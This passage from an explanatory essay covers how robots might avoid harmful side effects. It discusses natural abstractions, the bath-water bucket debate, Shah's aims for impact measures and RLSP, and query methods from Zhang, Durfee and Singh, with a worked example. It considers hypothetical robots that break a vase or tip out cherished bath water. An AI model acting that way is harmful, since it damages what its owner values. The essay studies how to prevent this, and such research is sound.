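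A mixed representation also loses no information. Someone with labels could train a classifier on u and v to detect a vase near the edge, just as Xie and Alanwar trained one to find a small ball in a video model's features. The theorem therefore does not rule out a robot learning good features from the world, given some assumptions, but even perfectly separated features would come without cost weights.

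### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, is a more optimistic answer to both the theorem and the bucket. It holds that the world's structure leads very different learners to the same high-level concepts. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away. A vase has to be intact to hold flowers, but the exact positions of its molecules don't matter. A system that has to predict the world efficiently should therefore learn the concept of an intact vase, even if no one labels vases.

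Donald Hobson made a similar suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's bucket. Some quantities, such as the total energy of a system or the positions of its largest objects, remain useful for predicting what happens next, while others, such as the speed of one speck of dust, soon become useless. Hobson would give the robot an hour to act and an hour to undo its action, then compare all the useful quantities with what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. If the water's salts affect whether a nuclear reactor explodes, this method would protect the bucket. If the water was going into a swimming pool anyway, the robot could tip it out.

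Armstrong replied that people's idea of "similar enough" varies too much for this to work. If they just need some liquid, purple alcohol will do, but they would accept no substitute for the bath water. Hobson had already said it would be equally unsurprising if some version of the idea worked or if none did.

The evidence for natural abstractions is mixed. Separately trained image networks tend to learn similar detectors for edges, and as vision and language models have grown larger, they have tended to become more alike in which things they represent as similar. But most of these models learn from photographs people took and text people wrote, so human concepts may be the source of the similarity. Shah is also unsure whether some features are natural or only seem natural because people already use them. The experiments by Locatello and colleagues are evidence against a strong version of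 the hypothesis, since models trained with the same method on the same data often separated the factors differently. But those models were small and learned only from unordered images.

Even a strong version would provide only the features. Volume, salt balance and "water from his last bath" could all be natural concepts, but a robot that learned all three would still have to find out which one the owner cared about. People can also value things that no accurate model of the world contains. In a comment on TurnTrout's post about impact, Wentworth gives the example of people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. It isn't clear what a robot would have to preserve for these people.

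### Shah's three aims

Shah, the lead author of the RLSP paper, has set out three aims for an impact measure that are hard to meet together.

- Prevent catastrophe. The measure should rule out every catastrophic outcome, whichever reward the system optimizes, among the rewards that the measure is designed for.
- Do what we want. For at least one of those rewards, the system should do what people want despite the measure.
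- Be value-agnostic. The designers should use no information about human values when they choose the penalty and the set of rewards.

Shah worries that no size of penalty would let relative reachability or AUP meet both of the first two aims.

RLSP does better on the second aim but abandons the third. Because it uses evidence of what people want, it doesn't have to penalize changes they would welcome, such as putting more apples in the basket. This seems like a good trade for a household robot, which may have to treat the bath water differently from ordinary water.

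RLSP isn't meant to meet the first aim either. Shah hopes only that it will prevent some bad outcomes without requiring more human supervision. He doesn't suggest that a powerful system should simply maximize the inferred preferences. Without a good model of people's mistakes, such a system couldn't do better than the people it learned from, so it would mostly leave things as they were.

### Assumptions that people share

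Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A designer could build a few of these assumptions into a robot.

Two assumptions would do much to determine which changes in Alice's room are bad, without requiring anyone to rate outcomes such as a broken vase. The first is that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which makes β positive and fixes the sign of every weight. The second is that they are about equally reliable throughout the room, which fixes the ratios between the weights.

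The second assumption is often false, as it was when Alice was half asleep in the kitchen. Some of the assumptions also differ between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other research in which the order of questions changed the values people reported. A few shared assumptions will probably work better for judging whether breaking a vase is bad than for judging changes people disagree about.

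### A few well-chosen questions

A robot could also ask people which side effects matter. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that when a task can't be done without side effects, someone has to say how much damage is tolerable, because that depends on the user. These answers are human labels, so the practical aim is to need as few of them as possible.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) developed a method for choosing the questions. The robot knows its goal and how the world works, but not which objects it may disturb. It asks about one object at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that there isn't one. The following example uses their numbers, with household objects in place of abstract features.

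The robot has to reach a switch. Both routes cross a carpet, then one moves a box and the other opens a door. The robot ignores a lamp in the corner, because no answer about the lamp could affect its choice of route. To choose among the other three objects, it gives each one a score:

score = P(allowed) × share of blocking sets that include it + P(forbidden) × share of routes that use it

A blocking set is a minimal group of objects that would close off every route if all of them were forbidden. The two blocking sets here are the carpet by itself and the box together with the door.

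| Object | Chance that the robot may disturb it | Share of blocking sets | Share of routes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0.75 |
| Box | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Door | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The robot asks about the carpet first. Half the time the answer is no, and it can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about the box, and then about the door if the box is forbidden. The expected number of questions is

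0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

A more obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the object on it most likely to be allowed. It starts with the box or the door and takes 2.24 questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Their scoring rule and a slightly slower variant both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, so approximating it was worthwhile. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers a robot that already has a permitted route and may ask one question about several objects to find a better one. Its method chooses the question that minimizes worst-case regret, and in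 1,500 simulated trials that question was always as good as the one found by exhaustive search.

Evidence from the room can reduce the number of questions further. If the robot concludes from a worn track across the carpet that people walk on it, the robot needs to ask only about the box and perhaps the door, for an average of 1.4 questions. But the answers are only yes or no, so they don't show how much worse one kind of damage is than another. If every route disturbs something forbidden, the robot stops instead of choosing the least harmful one.

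The robot also needs the right features before it can ask a useful question. If it represents the bucket only by how much water is inside at the end of the task, then refilling the bucket from the pool restores everything the robot represents about it. The robot would have no reason to ask the owner about the bath water before tipping it out.
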